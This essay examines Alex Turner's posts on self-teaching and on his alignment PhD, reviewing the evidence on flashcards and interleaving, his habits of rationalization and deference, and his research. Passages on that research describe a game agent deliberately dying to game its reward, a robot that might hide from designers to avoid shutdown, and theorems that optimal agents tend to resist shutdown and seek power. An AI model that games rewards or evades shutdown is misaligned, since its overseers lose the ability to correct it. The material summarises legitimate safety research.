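# Alex Turner's lessons from an alignment PhD: self-teaching, rationalization and research habits

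## Alex Turner, his two posts and the research they look back on

Alex Turner is an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout. During and just after his PhD at Oregon State University, he published two essays about how he had studied and worked on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* (2021) gives his advice on learning mathematics and science from textbooks: review flashcards every day, read several books at once, choose easier ones, skip much of each, and accept approximate explanations. *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022) describes his mistakes as a researcher. He had studied to catch up with people he admired, written so that nobody could fault him, deferred to high-status people, and stayed with problems that felt comfortable. He says several of these habits lasted because he could readily justify them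 with respectable reasons.

Turner's PhD was on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. This is difficult partly because designers often have to express their wishes as a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training, and the system then learns whatever scores well. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions a game-playing program that learned to die on purpose before a level in which points were harder to earn at first.

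Rationalization means finding reasons for a conclusion or choice that something else, such as comfort or status, actually determined. Someone who dreads the dentist lets an appointment lapse and explains that work is busy this month. Work may really be busy, but in a quiet month he would have let the appointment lapse anyway and blamed money. He believes his explanation, so the habit is hard for him to notice. In Turner's clearest example, his fellow researcher Daniel Filan suggested in 2019 that Turner draw up a picture of the whole alignment problem, and Turner told himself that it made more sense to read more papers first.

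### From chemistry to alignment

Turner started the PhD in the fall of 2016 and first worked on computational chemistry. He described leaving that field in *Swimming Upstream* (2018), which he wrote while he was still making the change. In January 2018 he had just finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and was curious about AI safety as something to pursue later. Then he saw a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and a research proposal, and he had not yet read any results in the field. He opened a 29-page survey of open problems and chose the one that interested him most. After about twenty minutes of thought he had an idea, and he wrote code to try to break it. The idea held up, and he applied.

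Around the same time, Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality asked Turner why he was working on molecules. He had no good answer, and realized afterwards that he had been avoiding the question. Switching was difficult because his adviser disagreed with him about the importance of safety measures for more advanced systems, and leaving meant giving up a paid position with no promise of funding after the summer. Turner asked researchers and friends for advice, and imagined regretting the switch a year later to see what reasons came to mind. CHAI accepted him, he found a new adviser, and he spent the summer working with Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Filan, interviewing Turner for the podcast AXRP (2021), introduced him as a student of Prasad Tadepalli who studies AI systems in terms of the range of goals they can achieve.

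In 2018 he also began *Becoming Stronger*, a series of posts that contains thirteen textbook reviews, from set theory to Euclid, before the self-teaching post of January 2021. The second essay followed in 2022, at the end of his PhD. It leaves out the first two of his six years because they would have made the list of mistakes far too long.

After a postdoc at CHAI, Turner went to Google DeepMind, where he worked on AI safety for more than two years, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026). He left in 2026 after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. His July 2026 essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, recounts months of trying to prevent the deal, whose restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance he considered non-binding. Fortune (2026) quoted his public criticism of the deal in May, while he still worked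 at DeepMind.

Both posts did well on LessWrong. In February 2026 the first had 378 points and 77 comments and the second had 334 points and 67 comments, the two highest scores in the series. The first also came 68th in the forum's retrospective vote on posts from 2021 (*Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 2023), and a moderator chose the second for the forum's curated list. But one reviewer of the first post had tried several times to keep up a flashcard habit and never managed it, though he endorsed the other four lessons, and a reader of the second thought that most of the social "mistakes" were ordinary stages in a PhD. The votes are evidence that readers liked the posts, but they don't show whether the advice worked for them.

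### Attainable utility preservation

Turner first studied how to keep a system with a faulty reward function from doing lasting damage before its designers can correct the fault. A penalty meant to do this is called an impact measure. Earlier proposals penalized changes to features of the world, or the loss of states the system could once have reached. Turner and colleagues instead penalize changes in the system's ability to achieve other goals. Their running example is a robot assistant in a factory. If it spills paint, it hinders every goal that requires a clean floor, and if it breaks an expensive machine, it hinders the production of everything that machine could have made. The goal the designers had in mind is likely to be among those affected, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue many goals will often protect that one too, even though nobody has managed to write it down.

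They named the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies the main reward function *R* and a set of auxiliary ones, *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, which can be random. For each auxiliary function the robot learns a Q-value, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*): the total reward it could collect on that function if it took action *a* in situation *s* and acted as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The robot then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

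$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)} \times \text{PENALTY}(s,a)$$

Suppose there is a single auxiliary goal, worth 10 after doing nothing and 4 after breaking a vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is the difference, 6, multiplied by λ, which the designer sets, and divided by SCALE, which can be the total auxiliary value of doing nothing (here 10). With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 6/10, or about 0.4, while the robot earns 1 for reaching its goal. Walking around the vase might take two extra steps. At the discount rate in the experiments, that delay reduces the reward by less than one percent, in addition to any small penalties for the extra steps.

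The absolute value in the formula penalizes gains in the robot's ability as well as losses. Gains need a penalty, even though nobody minds a robot becoming better at the right goal, because a robot can also gain by avoiding shutdown. If its designers are about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything, so hiding from them would count as a large gain over doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would let the robot hide without penalty.

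The team tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Five random auxiliary goals were enough, although one would expect to need an enormous number to find one that resembled "avoid side effects". The simplest version failed the off-switch test. Shutdown was two steps away, so after one step of doing nothing the robot was still running, and waiting looked almost as good as disabling the switch. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, the penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given 250. Having the robot simulate several steps ahead before comparing fixed this.

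Choosing λ takes trial and error. When the robot reaches its goal, the episode ends, every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero, the penalty equals SCALE, and the reward for success is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the robot therefore never finishes the job. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a recent attempt to build on AUP, lists three limitations of the original: it has no principled way to choose λ, it requires computing the auxiliary Q-values, and it gives no guarantee about how often violations occur. The paper proposes replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ during operation to bound the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Researchers are still trying to improve AUP, although by 2022 Turner himself had called it pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence.

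### The power-seeking theorems

AUP discourages a system from changing its ability to achieve goals. The second line of research concerns whether capable systems would tend to increase that ability. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had argued that they would, since almost any goal is easier to reach if the system survives and has more resources. Critics including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador suspected that this argument projects human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a version of the claim that they could prove.

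They work with Markov decision processes: a finite set of states, actions that move the system between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on reward. Power, in their definition, is the ability to achieve a range of goals, averaged over those goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\right]$$

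Here 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions, and *V*\* is the most reward the system can collect starting from state *s*, when a reward's value is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the system can't control where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the system can never leave has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. If the system can instead choose between two states to settle in, its starting state has POWER 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

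Suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Suppose also that only the final outcome matters and that the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one requires staying on is 3/4. If staying on led to a thousand outcomes, the probability would be 1000/1001. Staying on is more likely to be the best choice because it leads to more outcomes, and the argument doesn't assume that the system wants to survive.

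The theorems don't need the random draw. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count its permutations, meaning all the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward lands on shutdown in 6 of them and on one of the outcomes beyond "stay on" in the other 18. The claim that most reward functions favour keeping options open uses "most" in this sense. The general result concerns policies that maximize average reward over unlimited time. Roughly, if relabelling the states turns the lasting outcomes behind one choice into part of those behind another, then at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In their Pac-Man example, a player caught by the ghosts stays on the "game over" screen for good, while a living player can still reach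 thousands of other lasting outcomes, so most reward functions make it optimal not to die right away. Most of those reward functions don't resemble the game's actual score.

It is less clear how far these results apply to real AI systems. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments, and trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated ones. The argument also counts every permutation of a reward function equally, although designers try to choose a good reward function, as Turner and his colleagues concede. A system that keeps its own options open need not take options away from people, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when it would. They still expected the main conclusions to generalize, and conjectured that optimal systems would gather resources at the expense of others. Turner combined both lines of research in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking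 by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and wrote the same year that he should have stopped working on them much earlier.

### One man's memory of his motives

The posts contain no experiment with a comparison group. They rely on one person's memory of why he did things, which is unreliable evidence, as Turner partly admits. He wrote the first post as the letter he couldn't send to his past self, and warned that good advice for that reader "may not be good advice for you". In the same post he explains that he had long misunderstood why he stopped enjoying textbooks, though his explanation had felt right. In the second post he asks whether readers would notice if the post itself were misleading.

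Turner says that he saw through the urge to catch up with other thinkers by the summer of 2021, but he dates most of the other corrections to the spring of 2022, a few months at most before he published. When he reported these changes in his habits, he couldn't yet know whether they would last.

*Swimming Upstream* allows a rough check on his 2022 account, because he wrote it four years earlier and without the later lessons in view. Comparing the two suggests that his descriptions of a bad habit deserve more trust than his announcements that he has cured one. In 2018 he already described a story he told himself, in which he had to "labor and study for long years before becoming worthy", and added that he would never endorse it. That is close to the debt to better-read thinkers that he describes in 2022, so he didn't invent the motive in hindsight, though naming it in 2018 evidently didn't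 get rid of it. The two accounts are less consistent about his insecurity. In 2018, in a half-joking list of new superpowers, he credited a rationality workshop with "permanent insecurity resolution". In 2022 he wrote that he had felt insecure about his credentials when he began in alignment, and that the wish for respect he then took up had put down deeper roots than he realized.

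## Teaching yourself mathematics: five lessons and the evidence for them

In early 2018 Turner read and reviewed about one mathematics textbook a month. He did dozens of exercises and thought hard about why each definition took the form it did. He estimates in *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* that he forgot about 95 percent of the content. Four months after reading a third of a graph theory textbook, he barely remembered the material that had been new to him. He stayed fluent in real analysis, which he used in his research, and he kept the general skills of writing proofs and reading notation quickly.

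In early 2020 an interviewer asked him to compute the integral of *x* log *x*. The usual method is integration by parts, which trades one integral for another that should be easier:

$$\int u\,dv = uv - \int v\,du$$

Take *u* = log *x* and *dv* = *x* *dx*, so that *du* = *dx*/*x* and *v* = *x*²/2. Then

$$\int x\log x\,dx = \frac{x^2}{2}\log x - \int \frac{x}{2}\,dx = \frac{x^2}{2}\log x - \frac{x^2}{4} + C$$

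This is high school calculus, and Turner had reviewed calculus the previous spring, but he couldn't do it. He failed the interview and went back to studying algebraic topology.

By then he had lost his love of textbooks, which he blamed on a wrist injury. He had hurt his wrists in 2018 while typing up his ideas on impact measures, and the injury disrupted much of his life for two years. In late 2020 he decided that this explanation was wrong. Around the time of the injury, he had already gained most of the general skill that textbooks could give him, and he wasn't retaining the facts. He thought some part of him might have noticed that he was wasting his time.

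That explanation also rests on introspection. The graph theory book and the interview show that he forgot things, but not that forgetting put him off reading. His better evidence is that after he began reviewing mathematics with flashcards in November 2020, he soon loved textbooks again and read them for about an hour a day. But his wrists had also healed by about then, so either explanation could account for the change. The advice doesn't depend much on which is right, since losing most of what you read is reason enough to study differently.

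### Flashcards and the daily workload

Turner's most important advice is to use spaced repetition, which means reviewing each flashcard at growing intervals, shortly before you would forget it. He uses a program called Anki. In college, it helped him learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days, and he got an A in an upper-level French course by studying only his cards. He didn't try it for mathematics at first because he had once failed to memorize dozens of lines of pseudocode with it.

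Anki shows a question, and the learner tries to recall the answer, reveals it and grades the attempt. A new card comes back within minutes, and then the next day. By default, according to the *Deck Options* page of Anki's manual, each later success multiplies the gap by about 2.5, so a card that has waited 10 days next waits 25. If the learner forgets a card, its gap drops back to one day. A newer scheduler, FSRS, uses a learner's past reviews to estimate how quickly he forgets, and times each card so that he has a chosen probability of remembering it, normally 90 percent. Raising that probability shortens the gaps. A card that would come back after 100 days at 90 percent comes back after 46 days at 95 percent, and after 9 days at 99 percent.

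Turner says that you can add the same number of cards every day and keep "a constant average daily workload". This is nearly true. Suppose a learner adds 10 cards a day and never forgets one, and the gaps start at one day and grow 2.5-fold. The *n*th review of a card then falls this many days after he adds it:

$$\frac{2.5^{\,n}-1}{1.5}$$

That puts the reviews at about days 1, 4, 10, 25, 64, 162, 406, 1,017 and 2,542. After a year, ten cards are due each day for their first review, ten for their second, and so on up to the sixth, for a total of 60 reviews. After ten years, the oldest cards have reached their ninth review, and the daily total is 90. The total keeps growing, but each further increase of ten takes about two and a half times as long as the last.

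Forgetting adds to the review load. If the learner fails one card in ten at each review and starts those cards over, the load after a year is nearly 90 reviews a day instead of 60. Anki's developers give a similar rule of thumb, about 200 reviews a day for someone who learns 20 new cards a day. The load also grows fastest at the start. Even without forgetting, it reaches 50 reviews a day within about two months. The developers describe users who studied hundreds of new cards in their first few days and were then overwhelmed by the reviews.

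Turner's own figures fit the calculation. When he published the post, he had used Anki for mathematics for 71 days and had about 900 cards, or 12 to 13 new ones a day. That should produce a little over 60 reviews a day, and Anki showed 58 due the next day. He estimated that he spent about 30 minutes a day on them. Over the following year he reviewed on 362 days out of 365, and Anki logged an average of 19 minutes a day. He suspected the real figure was higher, and Anki does by default count at most 60 seconds per card. Old cards take little of this time. In 2018 he had kept up a deck of nearly ten thousand French cards in about ten minutes a day.

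Turner changed how he wrote his cards. His early ones were long, and a reader surprised by their size asked what he did when he missed a detail. Turner replied that the card in question, on Lebesgue integration, was one of his largest and that beginners should break such material up. He would forgive a sign error that he wouldn't have made on paper, but he would fail the card if he had taken momentum for a scalar, a quantity without a direction. A year later nearly all his cards were short sentences with a gap to fill, such as "an open map is a function that [...]", and he thought he should have written them that way from the start. Because a long card has only one schedule, a learner who forgets one detail out of five must either fail the card and repeat the four he knows, or pass it and risk never learning the fifth. Anki's developers also recommend many simple cards over a few complicated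 ones.

### Whether spaced review works for mathematics

Psychologists have studied the spacing of practice since the 1880s. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) covers 317 experiments on it. In 271 comparisons with equal study time, people who studied an item on separate occasions recalled 47.3 percent on the final test, compared with 36.7 percent for people who studied it in one go. Only 12 comparisons showed no benefit or a loss.

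That result is very consistent, but it comes from tasks such as recalling lists and pairs of words, and in 229 of the 271 comparisons the final test came within ten minutes. Turner wants to remember theorems for years. The few longer experiments are encouraging. In six comparisons with a test 8 to 30 days later, the scores were 62.2 percent with spaced study and 32.8 percent without it. The best gap between study sessions also grew with the time until the test, which favours long gaps for long-term memory.

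Early evidence for spacing looked weaker in mathematics than in verbal learning. Cepeda and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Moss in which over 80 percent of studies on verbal material found a benefit, but only a third of those on intellectual skills such as computation did. Newer evidence is more favorable. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) pooled studies of mathematics learning and found a robust small to medium effect. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) found a moderate effect in classrooms generally, based on 22 reports with more than 3,000 learners.

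Murray (2025) reports in *Spacing and task complexity in mathematics learning* that the effect in mathematics is larger when people learn a topic in isolation than when they learn it as part of a course. One likely reason is that later lessons in a course revisit earlier ones anyway. Turner was reading books on separate subjects and seldom returning to them, so the larger effect probably applies to him. This kind of revisiting would also explain why he remembered real analysis, which he had to practise for his research, without flashcards.

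Anki also relies on retrieval practice, the idea that trying to recall something strengthens memory more than rereading it. There is less evidence for this in mathematics, and Murray concludes that there isn't yet enough to show a robust effect. Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues (2026), in *Testing frequency and student achievement*, found that more frequent testing had consistently positive effects, though not always significant ones, and practice tests seemed to help less with complex material. In a precalculus course that the education site Learning and the Brain describes, Lyle and colleagues varied how many quiz questions students got on a topic and how far apart the questions came. More questions and wider spacing each raised final exam scores by about 4 percentage points, and together they raised them by about 8.

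Most of this research compares two ways of arranging practice, whereas Turner went from hardly any review to daily review. He could expect to gain more than the spacing studies suggest because he was also practising more. The studies don't show whether half an hour of flashcards is better than half an hour of solving old problems.

### Readers for whom flashcards failed

The reviewer who endorsed everything except the flashcards failed to keep up the habit, and so did another reader, who had given up several times after turning nearly every sentence into a card. That reader couldn't tell what was worth remembering and said that reviewing felt like work. Turner's advice to add cards liberally would make that problem worse. He does suggest studying at the same time each day and rewriting any card you get wrong more than four times in its first week. But when someone asked how he had learned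 to make cards for mathematics, he replied that he had needed no trial and error, because he had already made well over ten thousand cards. His near-perfect year is therefore weak evidence that a beginner could keep up the habit.

Other readers thought he had the wrong target. One had studied full time for about a year and spent months reviewing 100 to 200 cards a day. Much of the material still didn't stick, while other things stayed without any review, and this reader came to think that deep understanding was more useful than repetition. Similarly, the alignment researcher Nate Soares, whose advice on self-teaching Turner had read, writes in *On learning difficult things* that a theorem sticks for him only once he understands why it matters and what problem it solves.

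Turner agrees with part of this. He told a reader that the key is to make cards only from concepts you already understand, and he recommends cards with small worked examples or short proofs. But he claims that understanding doesn't last by itself. He says he had understood the calculus that came up in his interview and just couldn't remember it.

One reader answered by solving the integral. The reader hadn't used integration by parts in years and had forgotten the formula, so started by guessing *x*² log *x*. Its derivative is 2*x* log *x* + *x*, which is twice the target plus an extra *x*. Halving the guess and subtracting *x*²/4 to cancel the remaining *x*/2 gives the answer. The reader thought Turner was right in general but had picked a bad example, since a deep understanding of what the method does would have been enough. It's a good objection, although the reader was working at a whiteboard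 by the bed, with no interviewer watching, and still had to remember how to differentiate a product. A card with the formula on it might have helped Turner, but regular practice on mixed integrals would probably have helped him more, because he would also have practised choosing a method.

### Several textbooks at once

Turner's second lesson is to read several textbooks concurrently. Mathematics builds on itself, and he thinks the brain needs time to absorb an idea before the next chapter relies on it. Studying another subject in the meantime means that no time is lost. When he wrote the post, he was reading a book on quantum computation, Evan Chen's *The Infinite Napkin* and a very easy introduction to physics, and he says he always felt he was learning something new instead of getting stuck. He had received the same advice years earlier and ignored it.

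The research that sounds closest to this is on interleaving. Most mathematics assignments are blocks of problems on a single skill, so a pupil knows which method to use before reading the question. Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues (2020), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, tested assignments in which no two consecutive problems needed the same strategy. They randomized 54 seventh-grade classes, with 787 pupils in total, and later gave everyone an unannounced test. Pupils with more interleaved practice scored 61 percent and the others 38 percent, according to IES, the US Education Department's research institute. The difference is 0.83 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in the order of homework problems.

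In *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Rohrer and Hartwig (2023) complain that some recommended teaching methods rest on one-off findings that don't replicate. A larger trial of interleaving is now under way and has so far shown a smaller effect. Matlen (2026), in *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, gives preliminary results for 813 pupils in 51 classes across eight school districts, who practised on a digital platform in a study designed to last a full year. Four weeks after the last assignment, the interleaved classes were ahead by 0.18 standard deviations, which just missed statistical significance. A third group of pupils has yet to be added, and the change of platform may have affected the result. For now, the earlier 0.83 looks like the top of the range rather than what a typical class should expect.

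Neither trial tests Turner's advice. Interleaving makes a pupil work out which method each problem needs. Someone who alternates between a physics book and an algebra book gets no practice at that if each chapter's exercises cover only its own topic. Reading three books at once is closer to spacing, because it leaves gaps between sessions on the same subject. But participants in the spacing experiments return to the same material after the gap, while a reader who returns to a book usually goes on to the next chapter. To study the way Rohrer and colleagues tested, a self-taught student would have to mix exercises from different chapters, including chapters finished weeks ago.

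### Easier books, unfinished and roughly understood

Turner used to finish every textbook he started, partly because he feared missing a crucial concept and partly because a finished book looked better on a résumé. He now recommends learning the most useful 20 to 40 percent of a book, putting it into Anki and moving on. He argues that crucial concepts come up everywhere, so someone who studies physics won't go twenty years without hearing of force. A reader pointed out that people tend to skip the hardest exercises, and the easier ones they complete aren't necessarily the ones that matter. Turner suggests asking an expert which parts to study, but many people who teach themselves don't have one to ask.

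Turner argues for easier books on the grounds that learning two things at once takes longer than learning them in turn. Someone who starts on fluid mechanics without knowing partial differential equations has to learn the equations, learn the physical laws written in them, and connect both to rivers and blood pressure. Turner would begin with a book that has no calculus. It teaches Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on a body in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid it displaces, which explains why logs float more easily than rocks. Later the student learns partial differential equations separately. When the student then meets the physical laws in mathematical form, only the laws are new, and they can be checked against what the student knows about logs.

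This limits the advice to read several books at once. Studying three subjects that depend on each other would bring back the confusion that the easier book was meant to remove, so the books need to be fairly independent, or each easy enough to follow without the others.

Soares read a book on model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, without enough practice in basic logic, and needed about three passes through each chapter. He first learned what the words and symbols meant, then what the theorems said, and only on the third pass why anyone would want to prove them. He spent only 30 to 50 percent of his planned study time studying, compared with perhaps 80 percent normally. He concluded that he should have read a logic textbook first, and when he read one afterwards, he found it very easy. He still called the ordeal an efficient way to learn both subjects, but wouldn't wish it on anyone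 else. That counts somewhat against Turner's argument, which implies that the hard book should have taken more time than it saved. Turner's argument may still hold for people who would have given up after the first pass.

In 2019 Turner gave up on a high school textbook he was reading to learn some chemistry. Chapter two covered the Bohr model, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets. The book said the model was wrong, and he got stuck on why electrons can have only certain energies, which takes quantum mechanics to explain. The material felt "fake" to him, and he gradually stopped going back to it without ever deciding to quit. He now advises accepting the approximate model, writing down what is confusing about it, and correcting it later when its flashcard comes up again.

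Turner supports his advice on unfinished books, easier books and approximate models only with arguments and his own experience. The arguments are sensible, but he had read the advice about easier textbooks and still made the mistake. He guesses that he failed to recognize a chance to apply it, so he suggests that readers decide at once when and how they will use any lesson they want to keep.

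## How the wish for respect shaped his work

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner says he studied analysis, geometry and topology partly to be more like three people he admired in the field: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. They knew a lot about subjects such as general relativity and information theory, and he felt "in the red" until he could match them.

Turner had good reasons for studying, which made his wish for respect easy to miss. He did want to know the answers, and much alignment research uses mathematics. The list of subjects was also comforting, because with it he always knew what to do next. He says he would have felt adrift without it. He thinks he could have noticed the habit in 2018 if he had been more honest with himself.

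Turner now thinks that rationality, LessWrong's word for reasoning well, depends on how you weigh evidence and decide where to look next, and that there is no ordered course in it. A reader asked whether it was also wrong to want to catch up with the better thinkers on the forum. Turner replied that this depends on the feeling behind the wish. Being excited to gain a skill that others have is probably fine, but he would quash the wish if it came from feeling like dirt. He suggested counting each new skill as a gain instead of measuring how far behind you are.

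Some of the science Turner thought he had to know was more a matter of interest than a requirement for research. A commenter who felt partly to blame for the pressure to know science had studied it largely because it was exciting, and guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful per hour. Christiano knew less science, but he usually already knew the point of the commenter's scientific analogies from mathematics or computing. Nate Soares had learned a lot of physics and said it hadn't helped his research much.

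### Writing so that nobody could object

Turner started out insecure, so he decided to become respected first. This was sensible up to a point, since other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste. But he came to worry about upvotes, winning arguments, and commenters tearing apart a whole post over a detail he hadn't defended.

In early 2022 Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, brought Turner what Pope called a new alignment paradigm. It started from the question of why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves, that is, directly stimulate their own brains' reward systems. Evolution can't have prepared people for that specifically, yet their values seem to hold up, and Pope wanted to know how AI systems could come to generalize that well.

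After a few days, Turner realized that he already expected, intuitively, that Pope was broadly right. He hadn't let himself think so because believing that anyone could solve alignment seemed insufficiently skeptical. He also noticed that he kept growing more optimistic and expected this to continue. Someone who gives a claim 2 percent today and expects to give it 5 percent next week should move to 5 percent now. Turner raised his estimate at once, and ended up with a credence of about 5 percent that Pope's idea was a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment.

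In the past, Turner would have worked out the unclear parts of the theory first, so that he could explain it better and avoid taking a risk. He calls this cowardice and social anxiety "dressed up as prudence and skepticism". This time he decided to publicize the theory quickly, although he thought there was a 95 percent chance he would end up looking a little silly.

Turner doesn't write out the calculation, but it is short. Let *B* be the benefit of publicizing the theory if it is right, and *C* the cost of looking silly if it is wrong. Publicizing it pays when

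$$0.05\,B - 0.95\,C > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad B > 19\,C$$

Turner thinks that AI could kill everyone, so for him *B* is enormous and *C* is some embarrassment. This makes the test too easy to pass. Even with a credence of 0.1 percent, *B* would have to exceed 999 times *C*, and it would. Someone who counted embarrassment as the only downside would publicize almost any idea about alignment.

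Readers' time is a better reason for restraint. If 300 researchers each spend three hours on a theory that turns out to be wrong, they lose 900 hours, or about half a working year. If we call this loss *R*, the condition becomes *B* > 19(*C* + *R*). *B* must also be smaller than it first appears, because Turner's alternative was to publicize the theory later and explain it better, so *B* is only what an early start adds. But the calculation leaves out that a theory can be useful without being a short path to solving alignment.

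The decision still looks right if the 5 percent was about right, since half a year of reading is worth a one in twenty chance of a large advance on a problem that Turner considers a matter of survival. But he made the estimate within days of becoming excited about the idea, when it was easy to overestimate. He also didn't give up on explaining the theory properly. He linked to a short account of it and was preparing posts on the background readers would need for what became shard theory.

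He still felt anxious when he disagreed with people he respected, and he still sometimes felt the urge to defend himself "just a little more".

### Deference and Pavlov's dogs

When a high-status person wrote something confusing, Turner used to skim over it, assuming he was probably the one misreading it. If asked, he would have agreed that too much modesty about one's own judgment is unproductive, but it didn't occur to him that a respected person's claim was obviously wrong. Pope, commenting on the post, added that a reader who does spot a simple mistake by someone important may persuade himself that it must be a more complicated one, to avoid insulting the author.

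Turner now lets himself have such thoughts, and gives an example from the week before he published. An account of Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments said that salivating at the sight of food is a "hard-wired" reflex that dogs don't have to learn. Turner doubted this, since a dog would need a built-in way to recognize food. After about eight minutes of searching, he found a passage in Pavlov's lectures about a Dr. Zitovich, who took young puppies from their mother and fed them only milk. When the puppies were a few months old, Zitovich made openings in their salivary ducts to measure their saliva, then showed them bread or meat, and they produced no saliva.

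A reader whose new puppy had taken a while to learn that kibble was food pointed out a gap in Turner's argument. Dogs might innately salivate at whatever they recognize as food, and learn only which things are food. Zitovich's experiment couldn't rule this out, because the puppies didn't know that bread and meat were food.

Turner answered that genes probably can't build in a "food" neuron, because what makes a neuron stand for food is how it connects with everything else the dog has learned. He thought they could build in something that learns to predict when the dog is about to salivate, since the dog's body supplies the right answer each time. This alternative is coherent. The puppies are good evidence against built-in recognition of bread and meat by sight, but they don't settle the matter. The reader's version is hard to test because eating bread both teaches a puppy that bread is food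 and makes it salivate, so it would learn to link bread with food and with salivation at the same meal.

Another reader noted that the account Turner quoted said only that Pavlov "started from" the idea, not that he was right. Someone replied that Pavlov knew better and that many modern retellings are sloppy. Adult dogs already salivate at food when the experiment begins, so the response is "unconditioned" only in that the experimenter doesn't have to train it.

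Turner's doubt was worth eight minutes of checking, though he claimed a little more than he found. This is also a single example, which he chose because his doubt proved useful. He doesn't say how often he has looked something up and found that the author was right.

The example also helps explain Turner's advice, near the end of the post, to mark each thing people tell you as an observation or an inference. Zitovich observed that milk-fed puppies didn't salivate at bread. The claims that dogs have to learn the response and that they are born with it are both inferences. Turner gives similar examples about people. Many say they are afraid to die, which is an observation, but the claim that evolution hard-wired the fear is an inference.

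For the same reason, Turner constantly asks friends for examples. If a friend says "I'm terrible at dating", Turner could offer reassurance, but neither of them would learn much. If the friend describes meeting a girl named Alice at a party and running out of things to say, they can work out why the conversation stopped and what to practise.

### Why the motive matters if the work was good

The same distinction between observation and inference applies to Turner's account of himself. He observed that he studied topology, but he inferred that he did it to catch up with Yudkowsky.

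One reader accepted that Turner had this motive but didn't see why it mattered. Broad knowledge is useful in alignment, so perhaps he did the right thing for a poor reason. Turner agreed that the actions weren't wrong, but said the reasons matter because of what happens afterwards. He learned mathematics because he wanted to be like Yudkowsky, and people on LessWrong praised him for it. In his view, the praise strengthened all the thoughts that had led to it, including the wish to be like Yudkowsky. Over the years he came to care more about respect and less about solving alignment. Nobody can see the difference between the two wishes when both lead to studying the same textbook, but it shows when the choice is between a respectable theorem and an embarrassing new theory.

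Turner presents this as his own model of the mind, and it resembles the way AI systems learn from rewards. He offers no test of it. He also says that he studied out of real curiosity, which the same praise should have strengthened too, so he needs to explain how much credit each thought gets. Readers received the post very warmly, and if he is right, their praise strengthened any wish for respect that had helped him write it.

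In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and give a plausible explanation instead. In one of their studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks objected that position may have affected the choice only indirectly, if people looked from left to right and tended to favour the pair they had seen most recently. Their denials would then be a smaller failure of self-knowledge than they seemed.

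Experiments on choice blindness avoid that problem. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They missed most of the switches and readily gave reasons, sometimes praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but had an interviewer guide people through a detailed description of some of their choices. For those choices, people noticed the switch 80 percent of the time.

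Turner's case differs from these experiments because he describes a wish that lasted for years, not a choice between two photographs. The results still give some reason to doubt his explanations, which he often wrote down years after the events. Being unflattering doesn't make a motive more likely to be true. But careful attention does seem to help, at least when the choice is recent, which supports his habit of questioning a motive while he still has it.

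### Whether these were mistakes at all

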